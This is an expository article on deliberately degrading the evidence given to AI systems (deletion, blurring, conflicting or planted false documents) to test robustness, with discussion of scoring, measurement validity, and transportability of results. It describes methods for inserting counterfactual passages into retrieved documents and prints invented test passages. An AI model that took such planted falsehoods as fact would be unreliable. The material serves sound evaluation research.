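# Controlled evidence degradation as a stand-in for real-world evidence problems

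## What it means to degrade evidence on purpose

Controlled evidence degradation is a method for testing AI systems. An experimenter takes a case, deliberately makes its evidence worse, records the changes, and compares how the system handles the original and damaged versions. Evidence here means the documents, records, images or tool results that a system receives for a case. Researchers use the method to learn how systems may behave in ordinary use, where pages go missing, notes are vague, sources disagree and people sometimes forge evidence.

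### How AI systems depend on supplied evidence

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many questions using only what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up where a fact came from by inspecting the parameters, and the facts stored there go out of date.

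Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around both limits by first fetching documents relevant to the question and then writing an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which named the technique, stressed that people can inspect and revise the store of documents directly, and can replace it as the world changes. The technique has since spread to consumer products. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Bing Chat among the services that draw on the internet.

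Early RAG systems typically retrieved once per question, according to *ITER* (2026), a paper on retrieval for search agents. A search agent is a model that issues repeated searches before it answers, examining the results of each before it searches again. Its evidence therefore depends on its earlier queries, and one poor document can spoil both the answer and the next search.

Other systems pass evidence along a chain. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, built a pipeline for consumer complaints about financial firms in which one model call makes a decision, a second audits it, and a third handles escalation. If a summary drops a date before the first call, the later stages may be unable to restore it.

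A model can still draw on its parametric knowledge when it is given documents, so a correct answer does not prove that the system used its evidence. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found many correct answers where the supplied text was not enough to answer the question, even after excluding questions the model could answer without any text.

### Four problems and their laboratory counterparts

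The simplest evidence problem is loss, as when a customer uploads a four-page contract and the third page fails to scan. Researchers imitate loss by deleting text or by using a summary that leaves things out. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted whole sentences or grammatically optional phrases, such as a date or a subordinate clause, so that the remaining text still read fluently. Rahman tested omission and lossy compression as separate conditions. The match with real loss is imperfect, because a fluent deletion leaves no noticeable gap like the jump in page numbers after a failed scan. Deletion also differs from a failed search, in which the search engine usually returns other pages in place of the right one.

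The date 03/04/2026 on a receipt is ambiguous because it could mean March or April. Joren and colleagues give the example of "Ali lives in Paris", which does not settle the country, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Experimenters create ambiguity by blurring an image or making a record less specific. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which damages spreadsheets and data files, gives two columns with different meanings the same header. Real-world ambiguity can also lie in the question. Wang and colleagues use the example of "Michael Jordan"'s birth year, which accurate documents give as 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor. Some edits belong under two headings because, for example, deleting the year from a date both removes information and leaves the date vague.

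Sources sometimes contradict each other, as when a shop's website lists its closing time as six o'clock and a map lists it as eight. Researchers usually imitate this by inserting a document that conflicts with the rest. *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024) describes one method: write a sentence that states the answer, replace the answer with a similar entity of the same type, have a language model write a passage supporting the altered sentence, and insert that passage at a random position among the five top-ranked documents. The similarity between the two entities is capped so that the replacement isn't just another name for the right answer. A document made this way is normally false by design, whereas the map listing may only be out of date. A reader can resolve the conflict over closing times by checking the dates, but a swapped name provides no such clue.

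Manipulation involves someone who wants a particular result, such as a fraudster who alters the bank account number on a supplier's invoice. Researchers imitate this by editing or planting a falsehood. Wang and colleagues take an extra retrieved document and replace the correct answer in it with a plausible wrong one. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, have a language model write documents with severe factual errors; one sample describes the impressionist Debussy as a Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. Neither procedure is as selective as the fraudster, who changes only the account number and can try again if the first attempt fails.

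The last two counterparts also overlap. A document with a swapped name contradicts the true document if both are in the set, but it is an unopposed falsehood if the experimenter removes the true one. Two studies can therefore make the same edit and report on different problems.

### The basic experiment

A case *i* consists of a question or task and its evidence *e*. An operator *T* is the rule or procedure that carries out the damage, such as deleting 40% of the sentences, and severity *s* is how strongly the experimenter applies it. A scoring rule turns each output into a number, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The paired difference for case *i* is then:

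*d*(*i*) = score on *T*(*e*) at severity *s* − score on *e*

The undamaged cases are the clean baseline. With right-or-wrong scoring, the difference for each case is −1, 0 or +1, and the average difference is the net change in accuracy. If damage turns 30 answers in 100 from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the average is −0.25. Rahman calculates these differences separately for each stage of the pipeline and leaves out any case that is missing one of the two runs.

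Suppose a researcher compared two groups of ordinary cases instead, one that happened to have good evidence and one that happened to have bad. The badly documented group would probably contain more obscure subjects and harder questions, and the model would know less about them from training. A gap in accuracy would mix all of this with the effect of the evidence. When the same case stands on both sides of the subtraction, its subject, wording and difficulty are identical on both sides, and so is the model's parametric knowledge, which leaves the damage as the systematic difference. (Parametric knowledge can still shrink the result: a model that already knows the answer loses little when the documents go bad.)

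Pairing has limits. The difference between a clean run and a damaged run reflects everything the operator altered, including side effects. Atanasova and colleagues chose deletion over replacement for this reason, since any new word might itself sway the model. The runs can also differ by chance, regardless of the evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) observed that an identical request could receive a different verdict when they ran it again. Only repetition or a large number of cases averages out this variation. Pairs are less closely matched with search agents. Rousseau and colleagues generate a new document for every query, and the clean and damaged runs of one question can follow different search paths, so the two runs may have no documents in common.

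Severity also has no common unit. Rousseau and colleagues set the chance that a returned document is factual at 0%, 50% or 100%, while Atanasova and colleagues vary the kind of phrase they remove, and no formula converts one scale into the other.

### One claim through four operators

Pavlíček and colleagues explain their fact-checker with an invented claim, *The founder of Acme was born in France*, and three passages: "Mira founded Acme", "Mira was born in Alder", and "Alder is a city in France". The checker returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. The correct verdict given all three passages is "supported". An experimenter can apply each kind of damage to these passages.

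Deletion removes the third passage. The remaining passages still show that Mira founded Acme and comes from Alder, but not which country Alder is in, so a reader using only the passages should answer "not enough information". Because Alder is fictional, a model can't have learned its country in training. If Mira had been born in Lyon, most models would know the country, and the right verdict would depend on which standard applies. Atanasova and colleagues told their annotators to ignore world knowledge, so by their standard "not enough information" is correct. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal system as one that answers whenever the text and its parametric knowledge are together sufficient, which makes "supported" correct.

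Under-specification changes the third passage to "Alder is a city in western Europe". The evidence is still insufficient for a verdict, though France now looks like a more reasonable guess than before.

Inserting a document adds a fourth passage, which states that Mira was born in Turin. The original three are intact, and the right verdict is "conflicting evidence". On datasets that offer only three labels, Pavlíček and colleagues count that verdict as "not enough information".

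Planting a falsehood means changing the third passage to "Alder is a city in Italy". The three passages agree and support "refuted", and nothing in them reveals the edit. The evidence is still sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense, because their definition requires only that the text yield a plausible answer, not a true one. "Refuted" is a correct reading of the documents but is false about Mira. A system can avoid this error only if it has another source to check against or relevant parametric knowledge.

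### When the right answer changes

Degrading evidence does not always change the correct answer. Atanasova and colleagues deleted part of the evidence in 3,000 cases and had people re-judge them. The label changed to "not enough information" in 2,225 cases and stayed the same in the other 775, mostly because the deleted words had no bearing on the claim. This proportion is not a general rate for deletions, because the researchers had balanced the sample by whether three models agreed that the remaining evidence was enough.

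Shi and colleagues build the distinction into their operators. Seven are meant to make a question unanswerable, for example by removing a column needed for the calculation. Twelve leave the answer unchanged, such as by shuffling the rows or by converting units and relabelling them. Ten experts then reviewed the results, and about one candidate in seven failed.

How an experimenter scores the outputs depends on how the damage should affect the answer. One rule, which suits shuffled rows, keeps the original answer as the correct one. Shi and colleagues apply it to shuffled rows only for questions that the model had answered correctly on the original file. Another rule, which suits a missing column, requires the system to abstain, either by declining to answer or by stating that the evidence is insufficient.

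A third rule gives partial credit, and researchers differ on what earns it. Shi and colleagues award 1 for a full refusal with a valid reason, 0.5 when a model notices the problem but still offers a speculative answer, and 0 when it simply answers. Rousseau and colleagues base partial credit on the quality of the evidence. A correct answer earns 1, a confident error earns 0, and abstaining or running out of permitted searches earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the proportion of documents that looked trustworthy, multiplied by the proportion that were relevant and the proportion that were factual.

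The Acme claim shows how much the rules differ. Suppose an irrelevant document replaces the passage about Alder, and all the documents are otherwise sound. Two of the three documents are relevant, so ρ is 1 × ⅔ × 1, and abstention earns ⅓.

| Output on the damaged evidence | Keep the old label | Expect abstention | Partial credit for noticing the gap | Partial credit by evidence quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
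| "Supported" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Not enough information: nothing places Alder in a country" | 0 | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| "Nothing places Alder, but it is probably in France: supported" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Refuted" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bare "supported" earns full marks under two of these columns and nothing under the other two. When a claim rests on a chain of facts, one missing link makes the verdict impossible to derive, yet the last column oddly gives a cautious system only a third of a point and a lucky guess a full point. Rousseau and colleagues call their weighting a design choice and discuss alternatives, such as giving less credit for exhausting the search budget than for saying "I don't know". They also report each type of outcome separately, and those figures are safer to compare across studies.

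### Why researchers inject damage

Natural failures are hard to study. Rousseau and colleagues point out that poor-quality evidence is rare in benchmark collections, and that researchers tend to notice the resulting failures afterwards and then struggle to reproduce them. They compare their simulated search engine to the simulators that expose self-driving cars to extreme conditions. However, some evidence problems are less rare than others. Joren and colleagues estimated that 55.4% of the questions they sampled from MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, came with insufficient text, so the complaint about rarity applies more to false and disreputable documents than to missing information.

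Labels that mark the decisive evidence are even scarcer. Pavlíček and colleagues trace one error on the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. Their checker retrieved the sentence that refutes the claim, and its written reasoning concluded "refuted", but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic validation rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no passage to back it. The final output looks exactly like the result of a failed search. The researchers could rule out a failed search only because annotators had already marked the decisive sentence, which seldom happens in ordinary use. An experimenter who deletes the sentence on purpose knows what is missing and can run the checker on the original evidence for comparison.

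## What theory requires of a stand-in

An experimenter can delete a page and measure how the deletion changes a system's answers. The people who run the system usually want to know something else, such as how often it goes wrong when customers lose pages. For them the experiment is a proxy, something measured in place of what they want to know. How closely a proxy has to match the real thing depends on the conclusion someone draws from it.

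### Three claims of rising strength

Showing that a failure can happen requires the least of a stand-in. Suppose a benefits office wants to know whether its AI system could approve an application after the proof of income has gone missing from the file. One documented approval is enough, provided that the approval was a mistake and that the proof could go missing in real use. The office doesn't need to know how often that happens. Finding no failures proves much less. If the system makes no mistakes in 1,000 damaged cases, the true error rate on such cases could still be as high as about 0.3% (by the usual 95% standard), and the system could still fail on a kind of damage that nobody tested.

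To show that system A is more robust than system B, artificial damage must rank the two systems in the same order as natural damage would, but it need not reproduce their exact error rates. If artificial deletion doubles every system's error rate compared with natural loss, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the artificial damage hurts A for a reason that is absent in use, for instance because A makes more errors when crude deletion leaves broken sentences.

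Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison of failure rates is meaningful when the two underlying quantities are worth comparing and the observed rates measure them accurately. They write about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from AI systems, but both conditions also apply to evidence damage. Their example of breaking the first condition is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. A larger sample would not fix that comparison. A tester would make the same mistake by deleting 20% of the sentences for system A and 40% for system B, or by rewarding A for abstaining and B for keeping its original answer.

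Checking whether models that do well on artificial damage also do well on natural damage is a more informative test of a ranking when the models have similar general ability, or after a statistical correction for differences in ability. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which examines translated benchmarks as substitutes for tests written in the language itself, points out that any two benchmarks will correlate because strong models tend to do well on everything. A high correlation across twenty models of very different ability may therefore reveal little about the proxy.

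The most demanding claim is that the deployed system errs at rate *x*. To support it, the test's error rates have to match the real ones, and the researcher has to know how often each evidence problem occurs. Chouldechova and colleagues' distinction between a description and an inference matters most here. "The system erred in 200 of 1,000 damaged cases" describes what happened in the test. "The system errs in 20% of cases with missing evidence" is an inference about cases nobody tested. A larger test would make that inference more precise but no more relevant to those cases.

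### Prevalence and error rate

A system's overall error rate depends on how often it meets each kind of evidence and how badly it copes with each:

*R* = Σ π_*d* *r*_*d*

Here *R* is the overall error rate and *d* is an evidence condition, such as clean, missing or contradictory. The prevalence π_*d* is the share of real cases in condition *d*, and the conditional error rate *r*_*d* is the share of those cases that the system gets wrong. Each case must fall under exactly one condition, so a case with both a missing page and a forged figure needs its own condition.

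Suppose a system's evidence is clean in 90% of cases, incomplete in 8% and contradictory in 2%, with error rates of 3%, 30% and 50% respectively. Then *R* is 2.7% + 2.4% + 1.0%, or 6.1%. The contradictory cases contribute the fewest errors despite having the highest error rate, because they are rare. A benchmark that gave each condition a third of its questions would produce an average error rate of about 28%. That average would fairly summarize the benchmark results, but it would be far too high as an estimate of the system's error rate in use.

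The equation is ordinary arithmetic and holds for any system. The difficulty lies in filling in *r*_*d*, because it refers to cases in which the problem arose on its own, whereas the experiment measures error after someone has imposed the problem. Causal theory has a notation for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write do(*x*) for an intervention that sets a variable to the value *x*, as opposed to merely finding it there:

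error rate in the experiment: P(error | do(page missing))

error rate in use: P(error | page missing)

In their models, an intervention replaces the equation that normally determines a variable with a constant. For a missing page, the replaced equation contains everything that makes pages go missing, such as a cheap scanner, a hurried clerk, or an applicant with something to hide. Any of these may also affect how hard the case is.

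The two rates can differ because of case mismatch, which occurs when the experiment damages different cases from those damaged in real use. For example, an experimenter may delete pages from a random sample of insurance claims, while in practice the claims that arrive incomplete are the long, disputed ones with papers from several hospitals.

They can also part because the artificial damage looks different from the natural kind, which is form mismatch. An experimenter who tests for unreadable invoices might blank out the total. A real coffee stain may cover the total and half the items above it, and poor scanning software may turn an 8 into a 3, so that a file with unreadable evidence looks like a perfectly legible one. (Later sections compare artificial and natural damage where researchers have measured both.)

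System mismatch arises when the tested set-up lacks parts of the deployed system. Many experiments give a model a fixed set of documents and record its answer, while the deployed system might search again, ask the customer for a missing page, or pass the file to a person. These extra steps may catch an error, but they can also fail in the same cases as the model. A human reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes on complete files may catch far fewer when reading the same incomplete file as the model. Combining their separately measured success rates as if they were independent would then overestimate the system's reliability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) addresses a related problem in evaluating AI agents and proposes a three-layer model of how measurement problems compound in multi-stage automated pipelines.

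### Which cases lose their evidence

Case mismatch alone can more than double an error rate. In an invented example, a system handles 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones. When evidence is missing, it errs in 10% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, however the evidence went missing. In use, evidence is missing in 5% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
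| All cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors if every case loses its evidence | 80 | 120 | 200 (20%) |
| Cases in which evidence is really missing | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Errors among those cases | 4 | 48 | 52 (43%) |

An experimenter who deletes evidence at random, whether from all the cases or from a representative sample, will measure an error rate of about 20%. The rate among cases that really lack evidence is 43% (52/120). The model behaves identically in both rows, but the rates differ because hard cases make up a fifth of the whole collection and two thirds of the cases with something missing.

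Random deletion can also give too high a figure. If the pattern were reversed, with evidence missing in 40% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones (perhaps because people don't upload routine paperwork), the system would make 38 errors in the 330 cases with missing evidence, or about 12%. The pattern of missing evidence also affects the clean baseline. In the original example, hard cases make up only 120 of the 880 with complete evidence, so a baseline that covers all 1,000 cases is slightly harder than the clean cases the system meets in use.

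Random deletion can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a second system errs in 25% of easy cases and 30% of hard cases when evidence is missing. Under random deletion, its error rate is 26%, and it looks worse than the first system. But among the 120 cases that really lack evidence, it makes 34 errors, a rate of 28%, while the first system's rate is 43%. A researcher can rule out such a reversal by showing that one system does better on easy and hard cases separately, since it then does better under any mixture of the two.

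*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes gaps in their own data. Here the AI system lacks the evidence and the analyst can often see the whole case, but the same question about the process arises. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook chapter, credits Rubin with three categories. Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of a gap, as with random deletion. They are missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance depends only on information that the analyst has recorded. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on something unrecorded, including the content of the missing item.

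In the example, the analyst can correct the mismatch only if someone has recorded which cases are hard. One third of the cases that really lack evidence are easy and two thirds are hard, so reweighting the experimental results gives ⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 60% = 43%, which is correct. Without a record of difficulty, the experiment yields only the 20% figure.

Sometimes no description of the remaining files can show whether random removal is a good stand-in for deliberate withholding. A system might, for example, approve every insurance claim whose medical report is missing. If 90% of claims are sound and an experimenter removes reports at random, the system is wrong 10% of the time. But real claimants have a reason to withhold reports that damage their case. If 70% of the claims with a withheld report are unsound, the same rule is wrong 70% of the time. The two sets of files may look exactly alike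 because they differ only in what the missing reports contained.

### What a robustness score measures

Even with the right cases, a researcher can misname what a test has measured. Suppose a system errs in 20% of cases after losing two fifths of the sentences in its evidence. Saying that the system "copes badly with missing evidence" goes beyond this result and attributes a general trait to it. Psychologists have long made the same kind of inference, from a questionnaire score to a trait such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a trait a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers postulate and assume to show up in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

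Some uses of a test do not require an account of what its score measures. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may still predict something the employer does care about. The test then needs only predictive validity, their term for how well the score tracks later performance. The equivalent for AI would be to compare scores on damaged evidence with errors in use. That comparison requires a trustworthy record of those errors, and many wrong decisions go unnoticed. It also supports predictions only for situations like those in the record. Predicting how a system will handle a new type of document requires an account of what the score measures.

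Cronbach and Meehl describe a theory of a trait as a network of expected relationships, some of which researchers can observe. If a score reflects robustness to missing evidence, a system with a good score should abstain far more often after losing the decisive sentence than after losing filler, and it should answer again once the experimenter puts the sentence back. Its results should be roughly the same whether the experimenter deletes the sentence or withholds the whole document, and changes to the page layout should make little difference. Any of these predictions can fail, but a failure alone doesn't show whether the test or the idea of the trait is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl also say that researchers should state how far a test is valid rather than conclude that it simply "is valid".

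They add that people first judged temperature by touch and came to trust the thermometer because it agreed with touch, but the thermometer eventually became the better authority. This complicates any comparison with field data, because when an experiment and a company's error log disagree, the experiment is not necessarily wrong. The log may contain only the errors that customers complained about.

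Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of the meaning someone gives a score, not of the test itself. The same deletion test can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. He names two main threats to validity and considers both present in every assessment. A test can be too narrow for the construct, as when a test of "missing evidence" deletes sentences but never includes a failed search or a lost attachment. A test can also measure things unrelated to the construct, which may make it too hard or too easy. For example, a system may fail because deletion left the grammar too garbled to parse, or pass by noticing the smooth style of the language model that wrote every planted document.

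Whether such a feature is irrelevant depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Messick gives the example of a subject-knowledge test that requires a lot of reading. The reading contaminates the score if the score is meant to show knowledge, but it is a legitimate part of the test if the score is meant to predict work that also involves reading. Similarly, garbled grammar is a flaw in a test of whether a model notices missing facts, but useful in a test meant to predict errors on badly scanned letters.

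Researchers have recently brought these ideas to AI evaluation. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, object to claims of general reasoning that rest on narrow benchmarks such as graduate-level exam questions, and propose a framework centred on validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat the evaluation of generative AI as a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face, and separate disputes over a concept from disputes over how to measure it. The disagreement over whether a system should abstain or fall back on its parametric knowledge concerns the concept, so deleting evidence more carefully would not settle it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) goes further and argues that researchers must apply the formal models of measurement theory to benchmark results.

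Common practice falls well short of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, drawn from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate, since a second reading of 46 papers found only moderate agreement between reviewers, and they describe benchmarks in general rather than tests with damaged evidence. In one of the paper's examples, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators contain numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good score would not predict performance on larger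 numbers. Similarly, if an experimenter picks short, tidy documents because they are easy to edit, the results may not predict performance on longer, messier ones.

### Carrying a result to another population

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature on generalising experiments consists mainly of "threats", lists of what might go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions under which a result does carry over. They suggest that researchers would rather declare threats publicly than state the assumptions they make. Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transportability tries to specify when a causal effect from an experiment can be applied to a different population.

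Their simplest example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at a given age in both cities, the answer is to take the effect in each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by New York's ages:

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_*z* P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*)

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome, *z* is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. For damaged evidence, *x* is a missing page, *y* is an error, and *z* is the difficulty of the case.

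The formula gives the result of treating everyone in New York. For a deployed system, the corresponding figure is the error rate if every case lost a page, which is 20% in the example of the 1,000 cases. That figure is based on the real mix of all cases. To obtain *r*_*d*, the analyst must instead weight by the mix among cases that really lack evidence, P\*(*z* | page missing), which gives 43%.

Reweighting also depends on choosing the right *z*. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial that recorded language proficiency but not age. Proficiency is correlated with age but has no influence on the treatment. If New Yorkers simply acquire language skills earlier, people with the same skill in the two cities may differ in age, and reweighting by skill gives a wrong answer. An analyst cannot detect this from the data on skill alone. An analyst who uses file length as a sign of difficulty can make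 the same mistake. Suppose that 90% of long files in the experiment are hard. With the error rates used earlier, the system errs on 55% of long files that lack evidence. If the long files in use are long mostly because of standard legal text, and only 30% are hard, the system errs on 25% of those that lack evidence.

Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible by drawing a diagram of causes and marking each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. An unmarked mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. If every mechanism is marked, nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

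Consistent responses are easier to assume for AI systems than for New Yorkers, because a developer can run the same version of the same model, with the same instructions, in the experiment and in use. It is then usually safe to assume that, apart from random variation, the model will respond the same way to an identical file. This assumption doesn't help with form mismatch, where the files differ, or with system mismatch, where something other than the model also affects the outcome.

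### The extrapolator's circle

Checking that two populations are alike can require knowing so much about the second that the experiment on the first becomes unnecessary. Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, traces the idea to LaFollette and Shanks and to a 2008 book by Daniel Steel. If an experiment shows that *X* causes *Y* through *Z*, a careful researcher will want to confirm that *X* affects *Z* and *Z* affects *Y* in the new population. But anyone who has confirmed both already knows that *X* causes *Y* there. The same problem arises for a deployed system when the only way to verify an experimental error rate is to grade many real cases with naturally missing evidence, because those grades would give the error rate directly.

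Khosrowi argues that reweighting falls into this circle. It corrects for differences in how common a factor is, but assumes that the factor works the same way in both places. His example is supplementary teaching, which may help pupils in one school and harm them in another where classmates look down on those who attend. Adjusting for the number of pupils who attend would not correct for that. Similarly, extra search results could help one system detect a gap in the file but lead another to fill it with something irrelevant.

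Steel's solution is to compare only the parts of the mechanism that matter most. His example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in laboratory animals, with a strength that depends on the species' metabolism. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Steel held that researchers could examine only a late stage through which any effect had to pass, because any relevant difference earlier in the toxin's path through the human body would show up at that stage.

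Khosrowi doubts that this works for predictions. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and fallen ill, so researchers could look for traces of what had caused the illness. A government that plans to hand out mosquito nets in a new region has no such traces to examine. Residents might hang the nets over their beds or fish with them, and existing data cannot show which, because nobody there has had a net. Both situations arise with AI systems. An investigator can follow the logs after a bad decision to see whether a missing document caused it, but there are no logs to examine before launch.

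For such cases, Khosrowi suggests using other kinds of evidence, including local people's knowledge, and testing parts of the mechanism separately. Researchers could try the insecticide on mosquitoes from the region, or ask residents what they would do with a net. The equivalent for an AI system would be to run the search component alone on the company's own archive and ask the clerks which papers tend to go missing and why. Khosrowi concedes that people misjudge or misreport their own future behaviour, and that such evidence rarely yields a number.

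Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, are more sceptical. They find it highly questionable that evidence about mechanisms can justify applying a result to a new setting, but accept that it can be a reliable reason not to. On that view, there is good reason to distrust the test result if the deployed system searches twice where the tested one searched once, but rather little reason to trust it just because both search once.

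The circularity is less severe for evidence problems than for many questions in medicine or economics, because some of the necessary facts are much easier to obtain than others. A clerk can count missing pages and sort the affected files into easy and hard without knowing whether the system decided any of them correctly. Those counts supply the prevalence and the weights, but they don't give the error rate or test the assumption that the system errs as often on naturally damaged hard cases as on artificially damaged ones.

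Even a few graded cases can expose a serious failure of that assumption. If the reweighted experiment predicts a 43% error rate and a random sample of 40 real cases with missing evidence contains only 5 errors, the prediction is almost certainly wrong. The sample alone would still be a poor estimate, since it is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 26%. A later section shows how to combine the two sources to estimate the error rate in deployment.

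### When people react to the system

The formula for *R* is hard to apply to deliberate manipulation because it relies on prevalence staying the same after an analyst measures it. A forger changes tactics in response to how well the AI system copes, while a faulty scanner loses the same pages regardless.

Suppose that 90% of the forged invoices a company receives have altered totals and 10% have altered dates. Its system misses 5% of the altered totals and 40% of the altered dates, so its overall error rate on forgeries is 8.5%. If forgers discover the weakness and all switch to dates, the rate rises to 40%, even though the system hasn't changed. They can also look for the fonts and layouts that work best with altered dates, which raises the error rate on altered dates too. They can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one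 of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. Real attempts would seldom be independent, but a forger who learns from each rejection may do even better.

When attackers can choose how to degrade evidence, the relevant measure is the worst error rate they can find and exploit, not the average over past cases. An experimenter who searches for damaging edits can set a lower bound on that rate, allowing for chance, but not an upper bound, because a cleverer attacker might find something worse. System A may also beat system B on a fixed collection of forgeries but lose once forgers have practised on each system.

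A tester can still report a useful rate by stating which attackers it applies to. Chouldechova and colleagues define a failure rate under attack relative to a threat model, which specifies what counts as success and the attackers' goals, resources and information. For example, a tester might report that forgers who see only whether the company paid, and who may submit 20 invoices, succeed in 30% of campaigns. Another team could check that claim, but they could check "the system misses 30% of forgeries" only if they knew who made the forgeries.

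Developers also react to tests, without any ill intent. Pearl and Bareinboim describe what happens when doctors adopt an easily measured sign, such as cholesterol, as a substitute for the outcome they care about. Drug companies rush to lower cholesterol, and the old relationship between cholesterol and the disease may no longer hold. Similarly, once a benchmark of damaged documents is well known, developers may be tempted to train on documents damaged in the same way. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem in school tests, where coaching may improve a pupil's thinking or only their test-taking. A model might learn to recognise the traces of one deletion program and abstain whenever it finds them, yet be no better at noticing a page that a customer forgot to send. A developer can check for this by testing the model on damage from an operator not used in its training.

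## Experiments that remove or blur evidence

The headline result of Rahman's study of consumer complaints (August 2026) is that success fell to zero under every kind of damage. The study's own tables support a much less dramatic reading, which shows how hard it can be to tell what a score on damaged evidence measures.

### A complaints pipeline with damaged files

Rahman drew 60 cases from a prepared set of sanitised files based on the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database. Each case came in four versions. The clean version was the baseline. The compressed version kept the broad story but lost detail, as a summary does. The partly missing version lacked required items but contained no contradictions, and the noisy version added distracting or conflicting material.

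GLM-5.2, a large language model, ran every version through the pipeline's three stages: decision, audit and escalation. The escalation stage was meant to correct earlier errors. The runs required 60 × 4 × 3 = 720 calls, seven of which failed for technical reasons and left no output to score.

Rahman scored format and success separately. An output had a valid format if software could read it and find every required field. An output with a valid format counted as a success if the model had also entered a positive "validity judgement" in one of those fields. Rahman uses success as an indicator of the broader property of Evidence-State Reliability, which is whether the evidence that reaches a stage is complete, grounded, consistent and usable enough for that stage's work.

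| | Clean | Compressed | Partly missing | Noisy and conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format, decision | 30 of 59 (51%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 35 of 60 (58%) | 46 of 58 (79%) |
| Valid format, audit | 30 of 58 (52%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 41 of 60 (68%) | 52 of 59 (88%) |
| Valid format, escalation | 25 of 60 (42%) | 43 of 60 (72%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 37 of 59 (63%) |
| Successes, all stages | 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

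Damaged files produced validly formatted outputs more often than clean ones at every stage. When Rahman compared the same cases with and without damage, the rate was 7 to 37 percentage points higher with damage, although the gains for partly missing files were small enough to be due to chance. However, all 85 readable outputs on clean files succeeded, while none of the 385 on damaged files did.

All 141 readable audits of damaged files reported that the evidence was degraded. Six were also flagged for false assurance. None of the 112 readable escalation outputs on damaged files recovered.

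A company that checked only whether outputs were readable would have seen this pipeline improve as its evidence got worse. That result doesn't depend on how success is defined. Rahman suggests that shorter files may leave the model less to fit into a structured answer, but did not test this, and warns that the low rate of correctly formatted outputs on clean evidence left a lot of room for improvement. The finding may disappear in a pipeline that formats nearly all its outputs correctly when the evidence is clean.

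### What the zeros measure

The fall in success barely measures how severely the damage affected the model. This conclusion comes from an analysis of the published tables, and Rahman does not draw it. Every clean output with a valid format succeeded and every output from a damaged file failed, so the fall equals the share of clean outputs with a valid format. At the decision stage, 30 of 59 clean outputs had a valid format, so the fall is 51 points for both compressed and partly missing files. If better formatting instructions had raised that share to 95%, the fall would have been 95 points, even if the model had treated the damaged files in exactly the same way.

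The statistical intervals around these falls have the same problem. Rahman calculated them by repeatedly resampling the cases, but the damaged score is zero in every sample, so the intervals reflect only the variation in clean formatting. The zeros also make it impossible to tell whether compression, missing items or conflict did the most harm.

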